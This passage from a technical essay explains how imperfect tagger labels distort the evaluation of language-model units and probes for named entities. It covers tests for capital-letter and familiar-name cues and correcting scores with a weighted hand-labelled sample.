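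Foody also found that a good classifier can have a correlation near zero when one class is very rare and the reference makes independent errors. This happens because even a low error rate in a large class can produce more mistakes than there are correctly labelled cases in a small one. If the reference mislabels 2% of each class, its correlation with the truth is 0.90 when one case in ten is positive but 0.56 when one in a hundred is. A unit that detects a rare entity type, such as works of art, could therefore seem worse than one that detects persons, even if the tagger had the same error rates for both types.

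*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with a reference test that misses many cases but gives no false positives. In the example, blood culture, the reference, detects half of typhoid patients, and a new test detects 80%. If the errors are independent, the new test also detects 80% of the patients with a positive culture, so its measured sensitivity is correct. If the two results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients, the share of patients positive on both tests rises from 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% to 48%. Dividing this by the 50% with a positive culture gives a measured sensitivity of 96%. The capital unit in text B has the same problem, with a recall of 0.50 on the gold labels and 0.96 on the silver ones.

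Errors that raise the score can also cancel errors that lower it. In another of their cases, the reference has a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%, and its results correlate at 0.7 with those of the new test, both among patients and among healthy people. The measured sensitivity is 78.6%, close to the true 80%, but the measured specificity is 98.3% instead of 90%. A plausible score is therefore poor evidence that the errors are independent. In text A, the capital unit's correlation rises by only 0.06 because a loss of 0.08 offsets part of a gain of 0.14.

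These examples assume a degree of dependence, which varies among real tests. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* assesses five tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, on 623 patient samples, using statistical models that treat the true infection status as unknown. The best-fitting model allowed three tests of the same type to depend on one another. Using bacterial culture as the reference, as is usual, had made all the new tests look less accurate than they were. In *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, researchers looked for correlated errors between laboratory methods of reading a genetic variant and found no convincing evidence of them.

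Foody considers independence especially doubtful when the classifier and the reference rely on the same phenomenon or process. This applies to a tagger and a unit that both respond to capital letters, and to a tagger and a language model that learned names from similar web text. Dependence is less of a concern in studies of attention to commas or of word length.

A tagger's published precision and recall are not enough to correct a unit's score, even if they hold for the text in question. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) compared formulas that correct a test's score from the reference's known sensitivity and specificity. The best formula worked well when the test and the reference made errors independently, although it could return impossible values, such as a sensitivity above 1, when fewer than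 10% or more than 90% of people had the disease. When the errors were dependent, every formula gave poor results unless the dependence was close to zero.

Estimating the dependence from the test results alone is also difficult. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* considers a new test used twice and a reference test used once, which together can give only eight combinations of results. The counts of those combinations are too few to determine all the unknowns in a model with separate accuracies and dependences for every test. The review therefore assumes that the reference is independent of the new test, which is the assumption most in doubt for taggers.

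### Training noise and test noise in probes

A unit has fixed activations, so wrong labels affect only its score. Because a probe also learns from the labels, errors in its training labels can change what it detects. Errors in training labels therefore need separate treatment from errors in the labels used for scoring.

Suppose the activations in text B show exactly which tokens belong to names and which have capital letters, and the probe is flexible enough to use both facts. With plenty of training data, it learns how often the tagger marks each kind of token: 95% for capitalised names, 5% for lower-case names, 30% for other capitalised tokens and 0% for the rest. It marks a token if that rate is above 50%, so it marks only the capitalised names. A probe trained on gold labels would mark all the names. The table gives the F1 of each probe on new text with the same proportions.

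| Training labels | F1, gold test labels | F1, silver test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Silver | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On silver test labels, the worse probe, which was trained on silver labels, scores much higher. Testing it on gold labels shows that it misses half the names, but not that the activations contain enough information to find them all. A researcher could wrongly blame the language model for these misses, which result from a rule the probe learned from the tagger.

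Random errors in the training labels would do much less harm. If the tagger missed 20% of names regardless of capitals and made no other mistakes, a probe with enough data would learn that each kind of name is labeled 80% of the time. It would still mark all the names, so its F1 with gold test labels would be 1.00. With silver test labels, its F1 would be 0.89, because the names the tagger missed would count as false alarms.

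In the formal analysis of *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (2021), noisy labels can be as informative as true ones if each label is drawn at random from the true class probabilities for that example. Logistic regression trained on several such sets of labels can even outperform logistic regression trained on one set of true labels. A tagger, however, normally outputs its highest-scoring label instead of drawing one at random, so it makes the same mistake on two copies of a sentence, and running it again adds no information. The paper lists correlated labelling errors as something its model doesn't yet handle.

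*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares random label noise with noise between easily confused classes, in a classifier trained on labels generated by a large language model. The researchers estimate that changing 3.5% of the labels at random lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, while the same amount of noise between easily confused classes lowers it by 1.3 points. They interpolated between runs with other amounts of noise, so the exact ratio is uncertain. One would expect noise between confused classes to do more harm, because a classifier can learn a consistent confusion but has no pattern to learn from random changes.

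Testing on held-out data doesn't remove the problem. The same paper points out that its held-out labels come from the same generator as its training labels, and so have the same kind of error. A held-out set shows whether a probe has memorised particular examples. But if the tagger regularly misses lower-case names, it will miss them in the held-out text too, and a probe that has learned to leave them out will be scored as correct.

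Even a perfect score from a probe trained and tested on silver labels therefore shows only that the activations are sufficient to imitate the tagger. This is still a finding, since a good tagger is hard to imitate without some information about names, but the amount needed depends on the text. In text B, a probe that could detect only capital letters would mark all 700 capitalised tokens and reach an F1 of 0.85 with silver test labels, while the probe with full information about names reaches only 0.90. A high score in such a text is very weak evidence that the model represents entities.

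### When rankings survive

Researchers often care less about the exact score than about which unit or layer scores highest. If every unit's errors are independent of the tagger's, the formula multiplies every correlation by the same factor, corr(Y,S), so the units' order stays the same as long as the tagger is better than chance. Their order by reduction in variance also stays the same, at least for units that correlate positively with names.

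Random label errors can, however, change how units rank by F1. For example, a tagger might miss a random half of the 1,000 name tokens in another text of 10,000 tokens and make no other errors. One unit fires on all 1,000 name tokens and 500 others, and a second fires on 650 name tokens and nothing else. With gold labels, the first unit has an F1 of 0.80 and the second 0.79. With silver labels, the first drops to 0.50 and the second to 0.57, because the missing labels make correct activations look like false alarms and the first unit has more activations. The correlations keep their order, falling from 0.793 and 0.791 to 0.546 and 0.544. Researchers who expect random label errors should therefore report a correlation as well as F1.

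With shared errors, the order depends on the size of the gap. Let r₁ and r₂ be the second terms for two units, and suppose the first unit is truly better. It stays ahead if:

[corr(N₁,Y) − corr(N₂,Y)] · corr(Y,S) > r₂ − r₁

For the entity unit and the capital unit in text A, the left side is 0.26 and the right side is 0.14, so the entity unit still scores higher. In text B, the left side is 0.28 and the right side is 0.48, so the capital unit scores higher. Errors that raise both units' scores equally cancel on the right side and don't affect the order.

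Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, found a similar pattern in simulated comparisons of medical tests. The bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities was fairly small in realistic settings. It was strong only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. Comparing a capital-letter unit with an entity unit creates exactly this situation. (They also found that odds ratios were biased even with uncorrelated errors, so the choice of measure matters in medicine too.)

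Better labels usually give more accurate scores. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) combined the outputs of several classifiers into substitute gold labels and used these to evaluate the classifiers. The quality of the labels correlated strongly with how well they recovered the true scores and ranks. But which tokens the tagger gets wrong also matters. Suppose the tagger in text B still marked 500 name tokens and 60 others, but chose them without regard to capitals. Its own F1 would still be 0.64, and so would the entity unit's silver score. The capital unit's silver score would fall from 0.85 to 0.40, and the ranking would be correct.

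Rankings of whole models have held up fairly well when researchers corrected human labels. The six taggers that Wang and colleagues rechecked on CoNLL-2003 kept the same order on the corrected test set. Two of them were almost tied on the original test set, at 90.64 and 90.65, and differed by 0.40 points on the corrected one. That difference is within the variation between training runs, so the higher-scoring tagger is not clearly better.

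Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found the same stability in image classification. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, but correcting or removing the errors in two image datasets left the ranking of models unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, however, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the small ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the prevalence of mislabelled images had been 6% higher.

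Those classifiers had trained on labels with similar mistakes, so the result is most relevant to probes trained on a tagger's output. A larger probe, or a probe on a larger language model, may reproduce the tagger's mistakes more closely, which could explain part of its advantage over a smaller one.

Comparisons between layers have the advantage that corr(Y,S) is the same for every layer, because all layers process the same tokens with the same labels. The second term can still differ. If a probe can easily read capital letters from a layer, the tagger's errors will raise that layer's score more, so the layer with the highest silver score may not be the best for names. Dalvi and colleagues found that clusters matching capital letters became more common towards the top of BERT, so this effect could be largest in BERT's upper layers, though other models may differ. A large difference between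 two layers is more trustworthy than the exact position of the peak, particularly if neighbouring layers have nearly equal scores.

Searching a whole network for the best unit is riskier. Suppose one unit in text B fires only on the 500 capitalised name tokens and another only on the 500 lower-case ones. Each finds half the names with no false alarms, so both have an F1 of 0.67 against gold labels. Against silver labels, the first has an F1 of 0.90 and the second 0.05. The second unit would be valuable evidence that the model can recognise names without capitals, but it would rank near the bottom and the researcher would probably never look at it.

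Comparisons between texts are unreliable even when all the errors are independent, because the tagger works better on some texts than on others. The entity unit is perfect in both invented texts, but its silver F1 is 0.89 in the news text and 0.64 in the forum posts. A researcher who saw only these scores might conclude that the model represents names less well in forum posts, although the whole difference comes from the tagger.

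## Testing whether a result rests on capital letters or familiar names

In the invented text B, the capital-letter unit outscored a perfect entity unit because it made many of the same errors as the tagger. A researcher can often detect this problem without labelling text by hand. The easiest tests reuse existing labels and activations, while others require another run of the model or new sentences.

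### Comparing a unit with a surface-only predictor

A surface-only predictor guesses the silver labels from the form of each word, without using the model's activations. The simplest one marks every capitalised token, as the capital unit does. The researcher scores the predictor and the unit under study against the same silver labels and reports both scores.

A small classifier makes a stronger baseline. Useful inputs are whether the token has a capital letter, whether it starts a sentence, its word shape, and whether it appears on a list of names. Sentence position matters because English capitalises the first word of a sentence whether or not it is a name. The names in the tagger's training data make a good list. If a study uses a probe, the classifier should be trained on the same labels and tested on the same text as the probe.

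If a unit scores no higher than this baseline, its score is not evidence that it detects anything beyond surface cues. But such a score doesn't show that the unit detects capital letters either. The entity unit in text B makes no mistakes, yet its F1 is 0.21 below that of the capital-letter rule. Researchers can test whether a unit detects capital letters by correlating it directly with the rule, which requires no tagger. In text B, this correlation is 1 for the capital unit and 0.56 for the entity unit.

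An average score can also hide how closely a probe follows a surface cue. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) compares a probe with a spelling baseline at matching names that refer to the same entity. With the dataset's original non-matching pairs, the probe did not beat the baseline in either of two languages. The probe was right on at least 97% of the pairs the baseline got right, but on only 25% and 0% of the pairs the baseline got wrong. The last two figures are very uncertain because the baseline got few pairs wrong, probably about 16 and 13 out of 240.

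It helps to compare a probe with a classifier that uses only surface cues, on text where those cues mislead. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict what capability a query calls for. On 220 queries with misleading cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher, depending on the label, than a classifier that uses only which words occur. For names, the equivalent is text with lower-case names and capitalised words that aren't names.

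An untrained copy of the language model is another easy baseline. Sellam and colleagues found that a probe could detect full stops in an untrained translation model, but did badly on almost all higher-level categories. If a probe for names does nearly as well on an untrained model as on the trained one, it probably relies on something present in the input, such as capital letters or the identity of the word.

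### Scoring within capitalised tokens

A unit that fires on every capital letter has the same activation on all capitalised tokens, so its activation can't be used to tell which of them are names. The table gives the entity unit's correlation with the silver labels.

| Tokens scored | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Capitalised only | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Lower case only | 0.45 | 0.22 |

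The correlations in the second row are below 1 only because the tagger makes mistakes on capitalised tokens too. The third row is a poor guide to the unit's behaviour because the tagger misses most lower-case names. Silver labels are good enough for the test on capitalised tokens, but studying lower-case names requires another method.

Sentence position can distort this test. Suppose that 450 of the 600 capitalised non-names in text A start a sentence, but only 100 of the 900 capitalised name tokens do. Suppose also that the tagger marks 95% of the names in either position, along with 30 of the 450 non-names that start a sentence and 60 of the other 150. A unit that fires on every capital letter except at the start of a sentence then has a correlation of 0.63 with the silver labels, although it responds only to case and position. Leaving out the first word of each sentence fixes this. The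 unit then fires on every remaining capitalised token, so its activation is constant, while the entity unit still has a correlation of 0.58.

To test for familiar names, the researcher can divide the capitalised tokens again, this time by whether they are on a list of names from the tagger's training data. Suppose that 600 of the 900 capitalised name tokens in text A are on the list, and that the tagger marks 594 of them but only 261 of the other 300. If none of the capitalised non-names is on the list, a unit that fires only on the 600 familiar tokens has a correlation of 0.61 with the tagger's labels over all capitalised tokens, so it could be mistaken for a moderately good entity unit. Among the 900 capitalised tokens that aren't on the list (300 names and 600 non-names), this unit never fires, while the entity unit has a correlation of 0.70.

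A name that is missing from the tagger's training data may still be familiar to the tagger from pretraining. The list is also a poor guide to which names the language model knows. Epure and Hennequin (2022), in *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition*, devised a test for this that works without the model's training data. It has two measures:

- For each word that the model splits into several tokens, take the probability of its last token given everything before it. A word that is a single token gets 1. Multiply the values for all the words in the name.
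- For each word after the first, take the probability of its first token given everything before it. Keep the smallest value.

In "Great Britain", both words are single tokens, so the first measure is 1 and the second is the probability of "Britain" after "Great". Epure and Hennequin treat names with high values as memorised and names with low values as unmemorised, and ignore those in between. They avoided perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, because it was lower on average for names with more tokens, which would have made those names look more familiar than they were.

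### Running the model on a lower-case copy

The next test removes capital letters from the language model's input but not from the tagger's. The researcher tags the original text, runs the model on a lower-case copy, and carries the labels over by character position. (A few characters need care, such as the Turkish letter İ, which can turn into two characters in lower case and shift every later position.) The labels come from the original text because many taggers miss most names without capitals.

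The capital unit never fires on the lowercased copy. The entity unit fires on the same tokens as before and keeps its scores, so it now ranks above the capital unit in both texts. The labels still contain the same errors, but a unit can no longer reproduce them by responding to capital letters.

A researcher can run this test on a probe in two ways. The first is to train the probe on the original text and apply it to the lowercased copy, where a low score shows that this particular probe depends on capitals. The second is to train a new probe on the copy, where a high score shows that the activations contain information about names even without capitals. The two results can differ widely, as they did for the taggers that Mayhew and colleagues trained with and without capitals.

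Training on the copy can also reduce the harm from the tagger's errors. On the original version of text A, a probe that can detect capital letters learns from the tagger to leave out lower-case names. On the copy, the probe can't tell which names had capitals, and the tagger marks 87.5% of name tokens overall, so the probe learns to mark all names if the activations still identify them. This is less likely to work on text B, where the tagger marks exactly half of the name tokens and the probe could learn either to mark names or to leave them out.

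A fall in the score is harder to interpret than a steady score, because lower case also changes how the model splits names into tokens and removes real information by turning "US" into "us" and "Bush" into "bush". The model may also handle the unfamiliar text badly in general. To check the effect of tokenisation, the researcher can compare only names with the same number of tokens in both versions. A probe for verbs is a useful control, because verbs rarely have capitals in ordinary text. If its score falls about as much as the score for names, the loss of capitals probably doesn't explain the fall.

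Lower-case text seems to disturb models less than some other changes of case. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) measured how letter case affects attention in 13 models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, putting the whole input in lower case typically changed the share of attention on the answer by less than 0.4 percentage points, while putting it in capitals raised the share by 1.16. This supports lower-casing as a test only indirectly, because attention to an answer is different from a unit's activation at a name.

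Capitalising every word also had little effect on attention, which suggests a companion test. In a copy with every word capitalised, a unit that responds to capital letters fires on every word, but most names keep their original spelling and tokens. If a unit separates names from other words in both copies, neither capital letters nor changes in how the names split into tokens can easily explain the separation.

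### Swapping names and other words

DeepBase includes a check that works like a controlled trial. The researcher takes a token on which the unit scored well, keeps the text before it, and replaces the token in two ways. A baseline swap leaves the value of the hypothesis function unchanged, and a treatment swap changes it. Sellam and colleagues give the example of a unit for conjunctions and the sentence "He watched Rick and Morty." Replacing "and" with "or" is a baseline swap, and replacing it with "chicken" is a treatment swap. For each swap, the researcher records the change in activation:

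Δ = activation after the swap − activation before the swap

If the unit behaves as hypothesized, treatment swaps should change its activation more than baseline swaps. Sellam and colleagues use a silhouette score to measure how separate the two groups of activation changes are. The score compares distances within each group to distances between the groups.

One of their experiments closely resembles the problem with capital letters. They trained a small network on strings of nested brackets, in which digits give the current nesting level, and pushed some units to follow the hypothesis "the nesting level is 4". They then replaced a 4 with another digit as the baseline and with an opening bracket as the treatment. The two swaps produced indistinguishable changes, which suggested the units had learned to recognise the character 4 instead of the nesting level.

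Swaps that test for names must vary capitalization separately from whether the word is a name. If the only swaps for "Baghdad" are "Paris" and "lunch", a unit that responds only to capital letters passes the check. Adding "paris" and "Lunch" solves this.

| Replacement for "Baghdad" | Capital unit | Entity unit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | No change | No change |
| paris | Change | No change |
| Lunch | No change | Change |
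| lunch | Change | Change |

The researcher should decide by hand which replacements are names. If a tagger labels them instead and misses "paris", replacing "Paris" with "paris" will count as changing a name to an ordinary word. A unit that responds to capital letters will then behave as a name detector would.

"Lunch" with a capital is unusual in the middle of a sentence, so it's worth including capitalised non-names that occur naturally, such as "Table 1", "Section 3" and "The University". *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that large language models often marked these as names when labelling entities, and that using larger models did not fix the problem. It is therefore doubtful that replacing the tagger with a language model would remove the dependence on capitals.

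Name swaps can also test whether a result depends on familiarity. The researcher replaces each tagged name with a well-known or obscure name of the same type and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The new name's label is correct because the researcher chose the name, but the tagger's errors about which words are names remain. If the tagger marked an ordinary word as a name, the swap puts a name where none belongs, and any names the tagger missed are still labeled 0.

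Epure and Hennequin swapped the names in sentences to test how much GPT-2 relies on names and how much on context. They gave GPT-2 four worked examples, two with names and two without, then asked it to pick out the names in a new sentence. They compared its results on the original sentences with those on versions that used memorised names or random strings instead, and concluded that the model seemed to rely more on the name than on its context.

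But the random strings were all in lower case, so replacing names with them removed both capitals and familiarity. Some of the drop attributed to unfamiliar names could come from the missing capitals. Testing each sentence with familiar and unfamiliar names, each with and without capitals, would separate the two effects.

Sentences written for the test can reveal errors that ordinary text does not. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons and scored as very good. For each explanation, they generated sentences that fitted it and collected sentences on which the neuron fired. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the sentences that fitted, and only 50% of the sentences on which they fired fitted the explanation. One supposed detector of the names of mathematicians,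 scientists and artists failed to respond to Stephen Hawking but fired on a sentence that described a software engineer without naming anyone.

GPT-4's scores came from the correlation between predicted and actual activations on ten passages, five of them chosen because they activated the neuron most. The scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 on the new sentences, so they did not predict which explanations would work there. A high correlation on selected passages is also weak evidence that a unit detects names.

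### Control tasks

A probe can score well by memorising which words are names. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised control tasks to measure how easily a probe memorises. A control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

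For parts of speech in ELMo, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2 on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have memorised far more of its answers. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to ten raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

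Accuracy is a poor basis for measuring selectivity when the labels mark names. If one token in ten belongs to a name, a probe that always answers "not a name" is about 90% accurate on both the real task and the control task. A better probe can then reach a selectivity of at most about ten points. F1 and AUROC avoid this problem. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random name token above a random other token.

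Control tasks don't detect a surface cue that the probe shares with the tagger. In text B, a probe that reads only capital letters scores well against the silver labels. It scores very badly on the control task, where the random labels are unrelated to capitals, so it appears highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property, which is too strong a conclusion for names.

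A different kind of shuffling can solve this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that might rely on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. The researchers shuffled labels among states at the same position, which kept the relation between label and position but broke every other relation. Probes trained on the original labels beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

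Researchers studying names can shuffle the silver labels among the capitalised tokens and, separately, among the lower-case ones. A probe then does best by marking every capitalised token, which gives an F1 of 0.77 in text A and 0.85 in text B. A probe trained on the real silver labels, with full information about names and capitals, would reach 0.92 and 0.90. The gain is 0.15 in text A but only 0.05 in text B, where the silver labels add little information beyond capitalisation.

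Some researchers also question the original control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so the best solution to the task is pure memorisation. The same is true of "Washington", which can be a person or a place. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control tasks ranked a prompt-based probe as the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks are still worth running for probes with hidden layers, but they only test for memorisation.

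### Conditional probing

Subtracting a surface baseline's score from a probe's score can be unfair to the probe. If the activations contain only what the baseline lacks, the probe may score lower than the baseline even though it adds something new. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline's information to the probe as well. Let B be the baseline features, φ the model's activations and Perf a probe's performance. The two measures are:

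Simple difference = Perf(φ) − Perf(B)

Conditional gain = Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets mean the probe receives both lists of numbers, and the 0 is a placeholder of the same length as φ. If performance is the average log₂ of the probability the probe gives to the correct label, both results are in bits per token.

For the invented texts, let B be whether a token has a capital letter, and let each unit in turn take the place of φ. If the probes learn exactly how often the tagger marks each kind of token, the results against the silver labels are:

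| | Text A: capital unit | Text A: entity unit | Text B: capital unit | Text B: entity unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple difference | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Conditional gain | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.03 |

In text B, the perfect entity unit ranks below the capital unit by the simple difference but above it by the conditional gain, although the labels are the same.

Hewitt and colleagues tested this on named entities with gold labels from OntoNotes. Their baseline was the model's vector for each word before the model reads the context. The two later layers of ELMo added 0.25 and 0.24 bits to that baseline. Simply subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score gave almost the same values, 0.24 and 0.23. Because ELMo reads characters, the baseline should already include much of the information in capital letters, so the gain is good evidence that ELMo also uses context to represent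 entities.

The conditional gain depends on what the baseline includes. If it includes only capital letters, a unit that responds to familiar names still shows a gain. Including a word vector accounts for most familiar names, but it also excludes from the gain any information the model encodes about a name regardless of context, such as that Baghdad is a city. Conditional probing doesn't correct the silver labels, so a probe can still show a gain by predicting tagger mistakes that the baseline doesn't predict.

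### Recent probes for entities

These tests would be useful for the probe that Morand and colleagues built to find entity boundaries. They trained it on labels from GPT-3.5, and it reached nearly its best performance after the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The model has done little processing by then, so the probe may rely largely on capital letters and familiar words.

On one multilingual dataset, Morand and colleagues' probe found 84% of entities in English and 91% in German, but only 41% in Chinese, which has no capital letters. They attribute the drop to differences in tokenisation and grammar, since the model learned mainly from English, but their results can't separate these causes.

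German capitalises every noun, so a probe that relied on capitals should produce more false positives in German than in English. The probe's precision was about 34% in German and 33% in English, which suggests that it doesn't simply mark capitalised words. Precision was low in every dataset because the probe detects many kinds of entity that the datasets don't label. The probe also found 96% of the entities in a biomedical dataset, where many terms have no capitals. Capital letters therefore can't explain all of its performance, but testing it on a lower-case copy of the English text would show more clearly how much they contribute.

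In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured whether mentions of the same entity form a cluster and mentions of different entities stay apart, including when two entities share a name. Surface cues help less here, because neither a capital letter nor a list of familiar names can separate two people called Washington. They too found that a few dimensions in the early layers hold much of the information about entities, so a good result in an early layer isn't always due to surface cues.

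### Capital letters as legitimate evidence

A model may be right to use capital letters, since they are evidence of a name in edited English. Human readers rely on them too, and may be slower to notice a name without its capital. A unit whose response weakens in lower-case text may therefore still represent names.

This objection is sound if the claim is that a unit merely picks out names in edited text, or that a model combines capital letters with other evidence to recognise names. Failing the lower-case test is then not a serious problem. But the unit must still pass the test on capitalised tokens, because a unit that responds equally to "Baghdad" and to "The" at the start of a sentence does not detect names.

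The objection doesn't apply to the claim that a unit responds to names however people write them, or that it will find names in forum posts, because both require good results on lower-case text. It also doesn't apply to claims about where in the network recognition happens, since an early layer may represent only the capital letter that later layers use as evidence of a name.

A researcher who claims that a unit detects names in general should show that it responds to names the model is unlikely to have memorised. A unit that responds only to well-known names may still be interesting, because a model that has learned that Baghdad is a city has learned something real.

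## Correcting the result with a hand-labelled sample

Tests for surface cues can reveal that a silver score is misleading, but they don't give the score that gold labels would have produced. To estimate that score, someone has to label part of the text by hand. A few hundred tokens can be enough, because the researcher already has the unit's activation and the tagger's label for every token.

### Drawing and weighting the sample

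The researcher sorts the tokens into four groups, by whether they have a capital letter and whether the tagger marked them, then draws a random sample from each group. The table shows this for text B, the invented forum posts in which half the name tokens have no capital. The fourth column gives the average result over many samples, so it may not be a whole number.

| Group | Tokens | Hand labels | Name tokens found | Weight | Estimated name tokens |
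|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised, tagged | 535 | 107 | 95 | 5 | 475 |
| Capitalised, untagged | 165 | 33 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Lower case, tagged | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Lower case, untagged | 9,275 | 400 | 20.5 | 23.2 | 475 |

A group's weight is its size divided by the number of hand labels in it. Each hand-labelled token in the largest group stands for about 23 tokens, and each one in the first group stands for five. The weighted sample gives the correct total of 1,000 name tokens. Without the weights, we would estimate that 26% of the tokens belong to names, when the true share is 10%.

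The same weights give the corrected F1. Let TP be the number of tokens on which the unit fires and the hand label is 1, FP the number on which it fires and the hand label is 0, and FN the number of name tokens on which it stays silent. Then:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The capital unit fires on every token in the first two groups. Its TP is 5 × (95 + 5) = 500, and its FP is 5 × (12 + 28) = 200. Its FN is 25 + 475 = 500, the number of name tokens in the other two groups. Its F1 is 1,000 / 1,700, or 0.59, the same as with gold labels for the whole text. The entity unit matches the hand label on every token in the sample, so its FP and FN are zero and its F1 is 1. Against the silver labels, the capital unit scored 0.85 and the entity unit 0.64, so the correction reverses their ranking.

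All three counts should come from the sample, even though the researcher knows the exact number of tokens on which the unit fires. Mixing exact and estimated counts can produce an F1 above 1.

Annotators should see each token in its sentence, without the tagger's label or the unit's activation. When Wang and colleagues corrected the CoNLL-2003 test set, they let annotators read the surrounding paragraph and encouraged them to look up doubtful names. Agreement between annotators was 95.66%. The annotators also needed rules for borderline cases, such as the CoNLL-2003 guideline that a country's name is a location even when it refers to a sports team.

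Small annotation errors matter most in the largest group. If annotators wrongly marked 1% of its ordinary words as names, the estimate for that group would rise by 88 tokens. A second annotator should therefore check all of the tokens marked as names in that group, of which there are only about 20.

### Where the uncertainty lies

A real sample won't match the averages exactly. If a group has N tokens, a share p of them belong to names, and the researcher labels n of them, the standard error of the estimated number of name tokens is:

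N · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error for the largest group is 9,275 × √(0.051 × 0.949 / 400), or about 102 tokens, so the estimate of 475 missed name tokens could easily be 200 too high or too low. The standard errors for the two capitalised groups are 16 and 10, and the group with 25 tokens has none because the annotators label all of it. The largest group accounts for about 97% of the variance in the total.

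The capital unit's corrected F1 has a standard error of about 0.04, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.51 to 0.66. This interval is wide but far below the silver score of 0.85. The entity unit makes no errors in any sample, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too low. Even with no errors in 400 tokens, the true error rate could still be about 0.75%. In the largest group, that would be 70 errors, enough to lower the F1 to about 0.96.

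The number of labels in each group depends on what the researcher wants to know. Sampling in proportion to group size would put 524 of the 565 hand labels in the largest group and lower the standard error of the total from 104 to 96. But it would leave only nine labels for capitalised words the tagger did not tag. The estimate of the capital unit's F1 would also become slightly less precise, because it depends on the capitalised groups.

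Using fewer hand labels in the largest group would be a mistake, even though the tagger seems reliable there. About 95% of the group's tokens are ordinary words, but the other 5% make up nearly half of all the name tokens in the text. Using 100 labels instead of 400 would double the standard error to about 204.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same danger when they used automatic scores to choose which language model outputs people should judge. Labelling more outputs from the less certain groups sometimes helped, but it increased the error when human judgments varied among outputs with confident scores. As a starting point, they recommend grouping outputs with similar scores, sampling from each group in proportion to its size, and weighting the human results. They also tested designs that use a first batch of labels to decide where to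 collect more. On one dataset, ordinary 95% intervals from the pooled labels contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, so fixing the sample sizes in advance is safer.

These standard errors are valid only if the sampled tokens are independent. Someone who writes one name without a capital probably writes the next one that way, so 400 tokens from 20 posts provide less information than 400 tokens from 400 posts. Labelling whole posts may still be worthwhile, since the annotator has to read the context anyway, but the standard error must then be calculated from the variation between posts.

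### Searching for missed names more cheaply

In the largest group, annotators label about 20 ordinary tokens for every name token they find. A second source of candidate names can reduce this work. It might be a tagger that ignores capital letters, a case-insensitive list of names, or a language model. It does not need to be accurate, because it is only used to divide the group into a part with many names and a part with few.

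Suppose the second source flags 600 of the 9,275 tokens, and 400 of those belong to names. The other 8,675 tokens include 75 more that belong to names. If the researcher labels 100 flagged tokens and 300 of the rest, the standard error falls from 102 to 54. Without the second source, the same precision would require about 1,400 hand labels.

The researcher needs to record each token's probability of entering the sample. Here it is 100/600, or one in six, for a flagged token and 300/8,675, or about one in 29, for any other token in the group, so the weights are 6 and 29. Treating the 400 labels as one random sample would give an estimate of about 1,600 missed name tokens instead of 475, because flagged tokens are overrepresented in the sample.

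Every token should have a nonzero chance of being sampled. Labelling only the flagged tokens would take even less work, but reweighting could not then correct for the 75 name tokens that both the tagger and the second source missed. These are probably the most unusual names in the text. They are also hard to count, since a sample of 300 labels would include only two or three of them on average. About 7% of samples would include none and give a misleading standard error of zero.

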